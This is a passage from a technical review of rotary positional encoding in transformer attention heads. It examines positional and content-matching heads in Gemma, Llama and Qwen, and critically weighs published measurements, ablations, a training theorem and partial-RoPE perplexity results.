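| 6 | 56.62 | 17.46 | 31% | 2.47 |
| 7 | 57.20 | 13.67 | 24% | 3.08 |

The head attends much more strongly to the previous token than to the current one. The previous token's smallest lead is 10.6, at the seventh token, which gives it almost 40,000 times the current token's weight. But the share of the bound averages only 32%, which corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees between query and key, compared with zero in the construction.

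The percentages for head 8 may be slightly off. The table gives a bound of 3.85 for BOS, which has no previous token, so the bound probably combines each token's query with that same token's key. That is correct for the current-token logit, but the bound for the previous-token logit should use the length of the previous token's key. If all the keys have the same length, the percentages don't change. If instead the queries have the same length and only the keys vary, the percentages for tokens 2 to 7 range from 19% to 46%. The choice of key therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between head 8 and the diagonal heads.

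Barbero and colleagues expected a gap because, in their account, a previous-token head has to learn the one-token rotation $R$, which is more complicated than making the query and key equal.

I̶t̶ is not obvious that this makes the task harder.

The head computes its keys with a learned matrix. Multiplying that matrix by $R$ gives another matrix of the same size, which training could have produced equally well.

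A more likely reason is that in a diagonal head, the query and key come from the same token, so even the parts that vary from word to word can line up. In a first-layer previous-token head, they come from unrelated words, such as "sat" for the query and "cat" for the key, so only the parts that all tokens share can line up reliably. The other parts make the query and key longer, which raises the bound without raising the logit.

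Training also puts little pressure on a head to close the gap, because the softmax depends on how far the previous token's logit exceeds the others, and that margin can be large even when the logit is well below the head's bound.

The current-token logits provide another check, which does not depend on the bound. In the construction, the current token's logit is the sum of $\|\psi^{(\ell)}\|^2 \cos\omega_\ell$ over the pairs. No frequency exceeds one radian per token, so every cosine is at least 0.54, and the current token's logit must be at least 54% of the previous token's. In head 8, it is never more than about 24%. No choice of $\psi$ could produce these logits, so either the keys differ considerably between tokens or the waves do not all peak at a distance of one. This departure from the construction helps the head pick out the previous token, because it widens that token's lead over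 the current one.

"Strikingly similar" therefore fits the diagonal heads but is too strong for the previous-token head. Head 8 resembles the construction in that a query matches a key much better from one position back than from the same position, but the details differ. A more direct test would compare the angle between query and key in each pair with the angle the construction requires. The paper does not report those angles.

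The close fit of the diagonal heads is also weaker evidence for a positional mechanism than it appears, because RoPE applies no net rotation at a distance of zero. A high score there shows only that a token's query resembles its own key, which a NoPE head could also achieve by matching content. Evidence that these heads are positional has to come from their long fast pairs and their behaviour on other texts.

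### Three heads out of 448

The tables cover three positional heads, only one of which is a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues report a similar diagonal head in Llama 3.1 8B, but they do not count how many of Gemma's heads are positional or how many of those use fast pairs. A researcher therefore cannot tell from their results how often a head with long fast pairs is positional, or how many positional heads a search for such pairs would miss.

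The measurements are also purely observational. The paper does not remove the fast pairs from head 8 to see whether the line below the diagonal disappears, although this would be a simple experiment because the logit is a sum over pairs.

The table allows a rough estimate of the answer. If the keys are nearly constant, rotation in the slower half of Gemma's pairs can change the logit between neighbouring tokens by at most 1% of the bound, or about 1 in this table. The measured leads over the current token run from 10.6 to 30.1, so almost all of the lead would have to come from the faster half. The share from the very fastest pairs is less certain, and Barbero and colleagues warn that the middle pairs, though short on average, are not zero and could still play a role.

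The purpose of the diagonal heads is unclear because the paper does not test what they contribute to Gemma's predictions. It describes them as implementing a "residual connection", meaning that they pass on a token's own information. Gemma already has residual connections, which add each token's vector to the output of every attention layer, so a head that only copied the token would be redundant. However, a diagonal head's value and output matrices can transform the token's vector before adding it back, which could be more useful.

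## Near-constant queries and keys in the positional heads of Gemma, Llama and Qwen

In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues counted Gemma's positional heads and switched off the fast pairs in these heads, neither of which Barbero and colleagues had done. They later presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML. They also looked for positional heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They attribute the heads' positional behavior to queries and keys that hardly differ from one token to the next before rotation. If they are right, only the rotation can make one token's logit higher than another's.

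### Scoring lines in the attention map

The researchers ran each model on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark built on long documents, and cut every prompt to 6,000 tokens. For each head they computed the slash score, the average attention weight that tokens give to the token a fixed number of places back. For an offset of $\Delta$ places and prompts of $N$ tokens, it is

$$s(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N}\alpha_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right]$$

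where the expectation is an average over prompts. They left out all weights involving the first four positions, because many heads attend to the start of the text by default. A head counts as "slash-dominant" at an offset if its score there is at least 0.1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score less than 0.002.

Counting the heads they list gives these totals:

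| Offset | Gemma 7B (448 heads) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Some heads appear in several rows. Gemma's L0H1 (head 1 of layer 0, both counted from zero) passes at offsets 1 to 4, with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at offsets 2, 3 and 4. It spreads its attention over the last few tokens instead of picking out one.

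Gemma's strongest previous-token head is L0H7, with a score of 0.904, and L0H4 is a diagonal head with a score of 1.000. These are almost certainly heads 8 and 5 in the paper by Barbero and colleagues, who seem to count the first layer's heads from one. Head 8 therefore stays fairly sharp over thousands of tokens, which Barbero and colleagues could not establish because their texts were short. Its score is exceptional. The next-best previous-token head in Gemma scores 0.364, and the best in Llama and Qwen score 0.560 and 0.699.

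The threshold of 0.1 is lenient, and because it applies to an average, very different heads can meet it. A head that always gives the previous token 10% of its weight scores 0.1, and so does a head that gives the previous token all of its weight at one position in ten and none elsewhere. The second head could be responding to content, like the Gemma head that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe. Du and colleagues propose a stricter definition that requires a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at nearly every position, but nobody seems to have counted how many of these heads would meet it.

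### The same heads on random tokens

To separate the effects of position and content, Cheng and colleagues made another 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, drawing each token at random from the model's whole vocabulary. These prompts have no grammar or common phrases, so a head that attends to the previous token because the two words belong together should stop doing so.

The paper tabulates the strongest heads at each offset, giving 38 combinations of head and offset. All but one kept at least half of their original score. The exception, a Qwen head at offset 4, dropped from 0.114 to 0.049. Eight of the nine previous-token heads in the table scored higher on random tokens than on real documents. In Gemma, L0H7 rose from 0.904 to 0.999 and L13H3 rose from 0.333 to 0.752.

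The test supports the claim that the pattern is built into the trained weights. It does not support the researchers' broader conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, since hundreds of heads in the same architecture lack it.

The higher scores also suggest that content affects attention. If a head's queries and keys were exactly constant, its attention weights would be the same for every text of a given length, and the two scores would be equal. L13H3 loses more than half of its previous-token weight on real text, most likely because ordinary documents contain tokens whose keys happen to match the query.

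### Measuring how alike the queries are

To measure how much the queries vary, Cheng and colleagues stacked all the queries of a prompt, before rotation, as the rows of a matrix. They then applied a singular-value decomposition, which finds the single direction that accounts for most of the rows' squared length, then the next direction, and so on. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the share of the first direction is

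$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_{\ell}\sigma_\ell^2}$$

$r_1$ is 1 if every query is the same vector, and about 0.008 if the queries of a Llama head point evenly in all 128 directions. $r_1$ was also computed for the keys, as was the number of directions needed to reach 95% of the squared length.

Averaged over the slash-dominant heads, $r_1$ exceeds 0.9 in every model for the queries, the keys or both. The average over all heads is lower. The vectors that enter these heads vary much more than the queries and keys. Their first direction has a share of only 0.17 to 0.46, and reaching 95% takes at least 155 directions.

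These are the values for the three strongest previous-token heads in each model:

| Model | Head | Share of first direction, queries | Share of first direction, keys | Directions for 95%, queries | Directions for 95%, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | L0H7 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma | L19H13 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma | L13H3 | 0.885 | 0.914 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama 3 | L0H2 | 0.957 | 0.860 | 1 | 6 |
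| Llama 3 | L14H26 | 0.965 | 0.788 | 1 | 23 |
| Llama 3 | L1H20 | 0.978 | 0.838 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 | L21H15 | 0.963 | 0.712 | 1 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 | L13H13 | 0.952 | 0.699 | 1 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | L0H6 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 3 | 1 |

Vectors that share a direction can still differ in length, so the researchers also measured their lengths. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths is at most 12% of their mean.

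If a head's queries and keys are both exactly constant, the amplitudes and phases in the cosine form of the logit, which normally vary between token pairs, are fixed for that head. The logit then depends only on the distance between tokens, and the line in the attention map lies at the distance where the logit peaks. In the ideal construction, all the waves crest at the same distance, but the logit can have a clear peak even when they don't.

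### Cones in Gemma and Llama, biases in Qwen

The matrices that produce the queries and keys are far from having a single dominant direction. In L0H7, the first direction of the query matrix has a share of only 0.18. The near-constancy must therefore come from how the matrix and its input fit together. Cheng and colleagues traced this in the first layer, where the input is just the token embeddings, the vectors the model stores for each token in its vocabulary.

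In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings were found to lie near a cone. They all make a similar angle with a central axis, like the ribs of an umbrella with its handle, so they have a similar component along that axis. A matrix that amplifies this component more than the others will turn very different embeddings into similar queries.

For each head, the researchers took the direction through which the embeddings contribute most and measured how much the embeddings' components along that direction vary. In Gemma, the standard deviation is 4 to 8% of the mean, compared with 953% along a random direction. The explanation fits Llama less well. The paper gives figures for two of Llama's first-layer heads with short offsets, L0H0 and L0H2, where the variation is 20 to 34%. This is much smaller than the 1,312% for a random direction, but hardly constant.

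Qwen2.5 reaches a similar result differently, by adding a fixed vector, or bias, to every query and key. One sentence in the paper confusingly describes the token-dependent part as much longer than the biases but credits the biases with the effect. For the keys, the measured biases are much longer, with lengths of 109 to 467 compared with 7 to 10 for the token-dependent parts. A bias of length 467 with a token-dependent part of length 7 gives a first-direction share above 0.999, which matches the value for L0H6.

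The biases matter less for the queries. In six of the seven first-layer heads with reported lengths, the query bias has a length between 8.5 and 17, while the part that depends on the token has a length between 5.6 and 7.4. The large biases therefore explain Qwen's near-constant keys in the first layer but only part of the similarity among its queries.

None of this covers deeper layers, where the input already mixes information from many tokens. Llama's L14H26 and Qwen's L21H15 have even more uniform queries than most first-layer heads, and the reason is not yet known.

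### The argument needs constant queries and constant keys

Cheng and colleagues describe both queries and keys as almost rank-one in their abstract and in a summary, meaning that each set of vectors lies nearly along a single direction. From their measurements, they conclude only that "at least one" of the two is close to rank-one. The figures for individual heads support this weaker claim. Of the 29 different heads in the table, 5 have a first-direction share above 0.9 for both queries and keys, 16 for only one of them, and 8 for neither.

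The difference matters because a fixed curve over distance requires both. Suppose the queries are constant but the keys are not, and write the key of token $j$ as a shared part $\bar k$ plus a remainder $\delta_j$. The logit is then

$$a_{i,j} = q^\top R^{\,j-i}\,\bar k \;+\; q^\top R^{\,j-i}\,\delta_j$$

The first term depends only on distance, but the second depends on which token is at position $j$. With constant keys and varying queries, each token's logits depend only on distance, although the shape of the curve can change from one query to the next. Constant keys, unlike constant queries, are therefore enough to ensure that it makes no difference which words came earlier.

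Llama has the less helpful combination, near-constant queries with more variable keys, in all six of its tabulated heads where only one share exceeds 0.9. This may be because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 share one set of keys among several heads, so the same keys may also have to work for heads that match content. Llama's L0H0 and L0H2, for example, have identical key figures in the table. Gemma 7B gives each head its own keys, and its two shares are much closer together.

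The damage from the remainder depends on its direction. In Qwen's L21H15, the remainder is about 64% as long as the shared part of the key. If it pointed in a random direction in the 128-dimensional space, it would typically change the logit by only about 6% of the product of the query's length and the shared part's length. Among 6,000 tokens, though, the largest change would be nearly four times that. Training may also have aligned the remainder with the query if the head makes some use of content.

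A second difficulty is that $r_1$ gives the most weight to the longest pairs, which are slow pairs in most of Gemma's heads. If the fast pairs had only 1% of the squared length, they could point in a different direction for every token while $r_1$ stayed at 0.99. Conversely, Llama's keys may vary mainly in slow pairs while the fast ones stay constant. Measuring $r_1$ separately for each pair would distinguish the two cases.

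The best evidence that the fast pairs themselves are constant comes from a different plot, which Cheng and colleagues show for only a few heads. It shows how much each pair contributes to the logit between one query and each earlier key. The fast pairs' contributions rise and fall in regular waves over distance, which would be impossible if their part of the key changed much from token to token.

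They also replaced query and key matrices in all kinds of heads, not just positional ones, with simpler matrices that keep only the directions the inputs mainly use, wherever a few directions were enough. This removed 6.5% of Qwen's query and key parameters and left its average over 21 long-text benchmarks unchanged at 37.8. Removing 5.9% of Llama's lowered its score on code from 49.3 to 36.0, but gains on other tasks offset most of this loss, so its average fell only from 38.6 to 38.0.

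A more decisive test would replace the queries and keys of each slash-dominant head with their averages and recompute the slash score. If the slash line still appeared on real text, the head would not need token content to produce it.

### Leaving a few pairs unrotated

In the experiment most relevant to fast pairs, Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 pairs of a head into three bands: pairs 1 to 21, 22 to 42 and 43 to 64. They left six evenly spaced pairs unrotated in one band at a time, such as pairs 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 in the fastest band, then recomputed the slash score.

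Without rotation, a pair contributes $A_\ell \cos\varphi_\ell$ at every distance. With constant queries and keys, this contribution is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. The experiment therefore removes the pair's positional contribution but keeps any matching by content.

The fast band mattered most in all three models, the middle band somewhat, and the slow band least. The appendix gives the scores of individual heads:

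| Model | Previous-token head | Original score | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six middle pairs unrotated | Six slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma | L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3 | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3 | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
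| Llama 3 | L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5 | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5 | L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

Barbero and colleagues singled out the previous-token head L0H7 for its long fast pairs. As they would have predicted, it loses 95% of its score when six fast pairs stop rotating. The six heads in Llama and Qwen lose about 80 to 90%.

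These losses are larger than the equal-amplitude example for Llama would suggest. In that example, leaving the same six pairs unrotated cuts the previous token's lead over its neighbours from 1.41$A$ to 0.84$A$. With $A = 4$, the previous token's attention weight would fall only from 99% to about 93%. The trained heads must start with smaller leads or depend more on those six pairs.

Removing the six fast pairs affected diagonal heads less. Gemma's L0H4 still scored 0.884 without them, and Qwen's L18H7 scored 0.967. A token's query can match its own key by content, so a diagonal head can use that match when the fast pairs are missing.

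The scores of the two other Gemma heads in the table fall by exactly the same amount whichever band stops rotating, and two more Gemma heads, at offset 2, behave almost the same way. Six slow pairs barely rotate over a few tokens, so they are unlikely to matter exactly as much as six fast ones. The equal drops seem more likely to come from a mismatch between the original and modified runs, for instance in the prompts. The paper also describes the bands only for heads with 64 pairs, while Gemma's have 128. Either way, these heads do not support the ranking of the bands, and the evidence from Gemma comes mainly from L0H7 and the diagonal heads.

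The small effect of the middle band makes sense given the wavelengths of its pairs, which in Llama range from about 470 to 28,000 tokens. These are too long to separate neighbouring tokens but short enough to lower the logits of distant ones.

The result for the slow band follows almost entirely from how little these pairs rotate. Over an entire 6,000-token prompt, the fastest pair in Llama's slow band turns by only about 1.1 radians and the slowest by 0.015, so stopping their rotation changes very little, whatever the pairs do in the head. The experiment shows that these heads do not need the slow pairs to rotate, but the heads may still use the content in those pairs. Oka and colleagues found little effect on performance when they replaced RoPE with NoPE in the pairs slower than the high-norm band, and the same caution applies to their result.

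### A training theorem with a demanding condition

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head from these ingredients. They prove this for a small transformer with two attention layers of one head each. Each prompt alternates between inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, and ends with an input that the model must answer. The answers in each prompt come from a hidden linear function. Because the inputs come from a small set, the final one has usually appeared earlier in the prompt, and the model can copy the answer that followed it. To do this, the model needs an induction circuit, whose first layer copies each input into the position of the answer just after it.

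The theorem assumes that:

1. All token vectors share one fixed component, the axis of the cone, stored in separate coordinates from their content.
2. The content coordinates fall in pairs so slow that they barely rotate over the prompt.
3. The frequencies of the other pairs add up to a spike: the sum of their cosines is high at distance zero and almost the same at every other distance.

The third condition requires constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $L$ such that, for every whole number $x$ up to the prompt length $N$ in either direction,

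$$\Big|\sum_{s}\cos(\omega_s x) - C_1\,\mathbf{1}[x=0] - C_2\Big| \;\le\; \frac{L\,C_1}{N}$$

Training changes only the query matrices. The researchers set all the others by hand, and train the first layer before the second.

The spike lets training adjust the logit at one distance without disturbing the rest. At each step, the logit at a given distance changes by $C_1$ times the gradient signal for that distance, plus $C_2$ times the total signal over all distances, plus a small error. The second term is the same at every distance, so the softmax cancels it. The signal is strongest at a distance of one because each answer directly follows its input, so the previous token's logit rises above the others. By the end of the first stage, each token attends to the one before it with weight at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the second stage, the other layer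 learns to find the answer whose input matches the final one. If the answers came $\Delta$ places after their inputs, the same argument would produce a line at offset $\Delta$.

The spike condition requires the model to have about half as many pairs as the prompt has tokens. A prompt of 6,000 tokens would need about 3,000 pairs, but Llama has 64. This requirement comes from the rank of the $N \times N$ matrix whose entry for positions $a$ and $b$ is the sum of $\cos(\omega_s(a-b))$ over the pairs. Each pair adds at most 2 to the rank, but under the condition the matrix is almost a multiple of the identity plus a constant, which has a rank of about $N$. The theorem also assumes that $N$ is far larger than the length of the token vectors, which rules out having that many pairs. For long prompts, the two assumptions can hold together only if the tolerance is looser than stated.

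To support the condition, the researchers plot the sum of cosines over the pairs that contribute most in the three real models. The curves spike at zero, but they match the condition only approximately. In the equal-amplitude example for Llama, the sum is 1.4 below its peak at a distance of one token and 21 below at 44 tokens, whereas the condition would make the two drops nearly equal.

The theorem is best read as a sketch of how training could turn a shared component into a previous-token head. It assumes that the shared component exists and that fast and slow pairs play different roles, so it cannot explain why either arises in real models.

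### Lines hundreds or thousands of tokens back

Some attention maps also have faint lines much further from the diagonal. To study them, Cheng and colleagues searched offsets from 500 to 5,000 and lowered the threshold to 0.001, about five times what each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. They skipped offsets from 5 to 499 because relations between nearby words would interfere with the measurement.

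The paper reports such lines in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. The main text attributes their absence to Gemma's context length, which is puzzling because the 6,000-token prompts fit within its 8,192-token training context.

In other respects, the long-offset heads resemble the rest. Most keep their lines on random tokens, though the scores of the two first-layer heads in Llama fall by about half, to below the threshold. Either the queries or the keys are again nearly constant on average. Leaving six fast pairs unrotated lowers the score of all 24 heads in the table, but leaving six middle pairs unrotated raises the score of 15 of them. The paper's conclusion that middle pairs matter more than slow ones therefore does not hold at long offsets.

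Fast pairs matter a lot even for a line 2,000 tokens away. Du and colleagues' explanation is that many of these lines are near-repeats of a peak much closer to the diagonal.

Qwen's strongest long line fits this account closely. The three highest long-offset scores in the table are all at offsets of 2,293 or 2,294. If a head has its main peak at the previous token, an echo at offset 2,294 lies 2,293 tokens beyond that peak. At that distance, with Qwen's base of 1,000,000, each of the seven fastest pairs is within about a ninth of a turn of a whole number of rotations, and the sum of their cosines returns to 93% of its maximum. If the angles were random, only about one distance in 60,000 would give a sum that high.

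Of the 14 Qwen heads listed at offset 2,294, 10 are also on the list for offset 1, while 11% of all heads in the model are on that list. Both second-layer Llama heads with a line at 3,827 are also on that model's list for offset 1. These heads may not need to attend to a token 2,294 places back. They attend to the previous token, and the fast pairs that make this possible also produce the distant line.

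The echoes persist even when queries differ slightly. Du and colleagues extended their theorem on near-repeats to queries and keys that vary randomly and symmetrically around a fixed average. For any target weight above one half, the weight at a given position falls short of the target with a probability of at least one in four once the length is great enough.

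## Slow pairs and matching by content

Most of Gemma 7B's heads are not positional, and in most of them a few slow pairs are long while the fast pairs are short. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs match tokens by content. Their argument has four premises:

1. A slow pair adds almost the same amount to the logit at every distance, so a match counts equally wherever the matching token stands.
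2. Gemma puts most of the length of its queries and keys into slow pairs.
3. Heads that respond to particular tokens use slow pairs to recognise them.
4. Models trained without rotation in the slowest pairs predict text at least as well as models with full RoPE.

The formula implies that slow pairs barely change with distance, as long as the text is short compared with their wavelengths. An extra word between a query and a matching key shifts Gemma's pair 119 by about 0.0002 radians and pair 1 by 1 radian.

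Measurements show that Gemma's slow pairs are long, but content matching is only one possible explanation. A comparison in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) supports it. A RoPE model with 124 million parameters also had long arrows at only a few frequencies. A similar model, with an encoding designed to keep content and position apart, had long arrows at high frequencies in every layer except the first. This would be expected if RoPE models make little use of the fast pairs because rotation disturbs their matches.

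### Gemma's apostrophe head

The main example of a head using a slow pair is in Gemma's first layer. In "I'm", which Gemma splits into "I", an apostrophe and "m", the head at "m" attends to the apostrophe. When the previous token is not an apostrophe, the head attends to BOS. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, compare this to an if-else statement. They also found that, in this head, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore adds very little to a token's vector when it attends to BOS, which it does by default.

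On a sample text, the logit is about 7 for an apostrophe one place back, about 2 for BOS, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. The apostrophe's logit is about 5 higher than that of BOS, so it gets about 150 times the weight.

Barbero and colleagues attribute the apostrophe part of the pattern to fast pairs and the BOS part to pair 119. In pair 119, all tokens other than BOS have nearly the same query arrow, $q \approx (-4.1,\ 11.3)$, and nearly the same key arrow, $k \approx (11.2,\ -3.5)$. The key arrow of BOS is $k_{\text{BOS}} \approx (-2.5,\ 1.3)$. The pair's contributions before any rotation are

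$$q \cdot k_{\text{BOS}} = (-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx 24.9$$

$$q \cdot k = (-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5$$

After the model divides by 16, these become 1.6 and −5.3, so pair 119 alone gives BOS about a thousand times the weight of any other single token. The logits quoted above almost certainly include this division, because otherwise the other pairs would have to cancel most of the −85.5.

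The slow pair contributes −5.3 to the apostrophe's logit, as it does for every other ordinary token, so the remaining pairs must contribute about 12 to bring the logit to 7. If those are the fast pairs, as the paper's account implies, their contribution depends on both the distance and the character. This could happen if the apostrophe's key had long arrows in the fast pairs and most other keys did not. The head's most specific content matching would then happen in its fast pairs, while the slow pair only separates BOS from everything else.

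### Rotating the BOS channel across the context

The two dot products hold at a distance of zero. Over 8,000 tokens, pair 119 turns by 1.64 radians, or about a quarter turn, which Barbero and colleagues call relatively stable. But a quarter turn is enough to reduce a perfect match to nothing, so the starting angles matter. In the cosine form, the contributions at a distance of $m$ tokens are

$$33.9\,\cos(0.000205\,m - 0.743) \quad \text{for BOS}$$

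$$141\,\cos(0.000205\,m + 2.222) \quad \text{for any other token}$$

The last column of the table gives the attention weight on BOS from a query at that position, assuming the other pairs add the same amount to every token's score.

| Distance (tokens) | Contribution for BOS | Contribution for another token | Weight on BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | −85.5 | – |
| 2,000 | 32.0 | −123.2 | 69% |
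| 4,000 | 33.8 | −140.4 | 68% |
| 6,000 | 29.9 | −134.2 | 61% |
| 8,000 | 21.1 | −105.8 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | −59.7 | 8% |
| 12,000 | −5.1 | −3.7 | under 1% |

Both contributions keep their signs throughout Gemma's context. The contribution for BOS turns negative only at about 11,300 tokens, and the one for other tokens turns positive only at about 12,100. The head would fail earlier, because by 10,000 tokens the tokens just after BOS have recovered enough to take most of the head's attention weight.

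The slow rotation also helps inside the context, because it makes pair 119's contribution vary a good deal with distance. If the pair did not rotate, every other token would keep its −85.5, and the weight on BOS from position 4,000 would be about 20% instead of 68%. This benefit depends on the direction of the starting angles. If both phases were reversed, the dot products at distance zero would be the same, but the signs would flip after roughly 4,000 and 3,200 tokens. Training may have produced angles that work best around the middle of an 8,192-token text, although a single head with rounded vectors could also show this by chance.

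### Does detecting BOS count as semantic?

In the first layer, a key depends only on which token it comes from, so pair 119 picks out BOS by its identity, and its attention is content-driven in that sense. "Semantic" is too strong a word for this. The pair gives "cat" and "dog" practically the same query and key, so it cannot distinguish them, let alone match words by meaning.

BOS is also an ambiguous case because it always comes first. In later layers, models may detect the first position instead of the BOS token itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) tested this by removing BOS from the text. Heavy attention to the first token collapsed in Mistral, but in the Llama models it weakened only in the first two layers and then returned almost to its former level.

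Pair 119 may be better described as a bias, a fixed default that other matches have to beat. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) uses that word for the keys of the first token, which are short but point in nearly the same direction as the queries. Gemma's BOS key is similar in pair 119. Its arrow is only 2.8 long, compared with 11.7 for other tokens, but it outscores them because of its direction.

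Barbero and colleagues show one more head with long slow pairs, which they label "semantic", but they do not work out what it matches. Shi, Yin and Li (2026) give stronger evidence in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*. They removed one pair's contribution at a time and measured how much each head's attention changed. Then they restored it and stopped only the pair's rotation. In two middle layers of Gemma 7B, the heads that attend most to the passage answering a question often depended on slow pairs whose rotation mattered comparatively little, as expected if those pairs match content. However, the same measurements show that much of the region where Gemma's arrows are longest does depend on position.

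### Why a rotating pair fails in a long enough text

The flips beyond 11,000 tokens are an instance of a general limit. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary pair cannot keep more than $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on a target token, wherever that token stands, once the text is long enough. The proof moves tokens around:

1. A token can get more than half the weight only if its logit is the highest.
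2. As distance grows, a pair's angle comes arbitrarily close to every possible angle. Any token with a nonzero key therefore contributes a positive amount at some distances and a negative amount at others.
3. If the target's logit is positive, move the target to a distance where it is negative. If another token now scores higher, the head has failed.
4. If the target still scores highest, every other logit is negative too. Move one of those tokens to a distance where its logit is positive, and the head fails.

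The argument depends on a token keeping the same key when it moves, which is strictly true only in the first layer. A NoPE head has no such limit, because its logits do not depend on distance.

"Long enough" depends on the wavelength. A perfect match becomes a mismatch after a quarter turn, which takes about 14,600 tokens in Gemma's slowest pair and about 640,000 in Llama 3's. This is why Barbero and colleagues think a larger base helps. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would make about two full turns over 128,000 tokens, so distance alone could spoil a match. With a base of 500,000, it makes about a twentieth of a turn over the same distance.

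A larger base also gives a head more pairs that are slow enough to use. In a head with 64 pairs, only 4 make less than a quarter turn over 8,000 tokens at a base of 10,000, compared with 22 at a base of 500,000. However, in small models that Oka and colleagues trained from scratch, a large base gave better predictions than a base equal to the training length on texts within that length, but worse predictions on longer texts.

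Real heads combine many pairs, which the theorem does not cover. Wu and colleagues extend the idea by taking one query and two keys and moving both keys back together. If the key that scores lower at distance zero overtakes the other, they call this "semantic reversal". Pairs that turn many times within the text add something close to random noise to the difference between the two scores, with an average near zero and a variance of about half the sum of the squared amplitudes.

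A larger share of these pairs raises the risk of a reversal, but if the share is too small, the head cannot separate neighbouring positions. Wu and colleagues derive a context length beyond which, under certain conditions, a given comparison must fail in one of these two ways. The bound applies to one comparison in one head, so a model can partly escape the trade-off by using some heads for position and others for content. They suggest this as a direction for future designs.

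### Training without the slow rotations

If slow pairs match by content and their rotation eventually disrupts that matching, a model should lose nothing when they stop rotating. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs. Setting $p = 1$ gives ordinary RoPE, and $p = 0$ gives NoPE. In Jerad and colleagues' terms, the unrotated pairs let the model compute everything a NoPE model can, and the rotated pairs add information about fixed offsets.

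They trained Gemma 2B from scratch, separately on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4.5 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. The base is 10,000 unless the table gives another.

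| Encoding | Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | none | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE | all | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | all | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| 0.75-RoPE | fastest 75% | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| 0.25-RoPE | fastest 25% | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| 0.75-RoPE, reversed | slowest 75% | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial RoPE | 75%, over the full frequency range | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

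0.75-RoPE has the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but its lead over full RoPE is only 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. The paper gives one number per setting and no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the lead is due to chance.

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much loss varies between training runs. Across three random seeds, the loss of a 217-million-parameter model, measured as the natural logarithm of perplexity, had a standard deviation of about 0.001 to 0.002. 0.75-RoPE lowers the loss by 0.0048 on Wikipedia and 0.0001 on FlanV2. If the noise is similar in Gemma 2B, the Wikipedia gain is probably real and the FlanV2 gain is indistinguishable from zero.

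Karypis and colleagues also trained models with 0.75-RoPE at five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. 0.75-RoPE slightly beat full RoPE at every size except the smallest. At 608 million parameters, for example, it lowered perplexity from 13.880 to 13.866, or 0.1%.

Their main experiment is more informative because the model learned the frequencies during training. The fast ones stayed close to RoPE's usual values, while those too slow for the training length moved towards zero. The result resembled p-RoPE, although one pair with a wavelength of about 2.2 times the training length became strongly positional.

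Results on longer texts are mixed. Shi and colleagues trained models of 380 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Rotating only the fastest 21 of the 32 pairs in each head left commonsense scores unchanged and raised the average on retrieval tasks from 27.7% to 30.2%. At twice the training length, accuracy at finding a single planted fact rose from 11% to 83%. In a finer test, accuracy was less stable, at 99% for 2,560 tokens, 24% for 3,072 and 80% for 3,584.

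*CoPE* compares full RoPE with abrupt and gradual cut-offs of the slow frequencies, after a training stage on texts of 64,000 tokens. The abrupt cut-off improved question answering at every length up to 256,000 tokens, but it lowered scores for learning from examples at every length tested and for summarisation at all lengths but one. The gradual cut-off did better than both other methods in question answering and summarisation.

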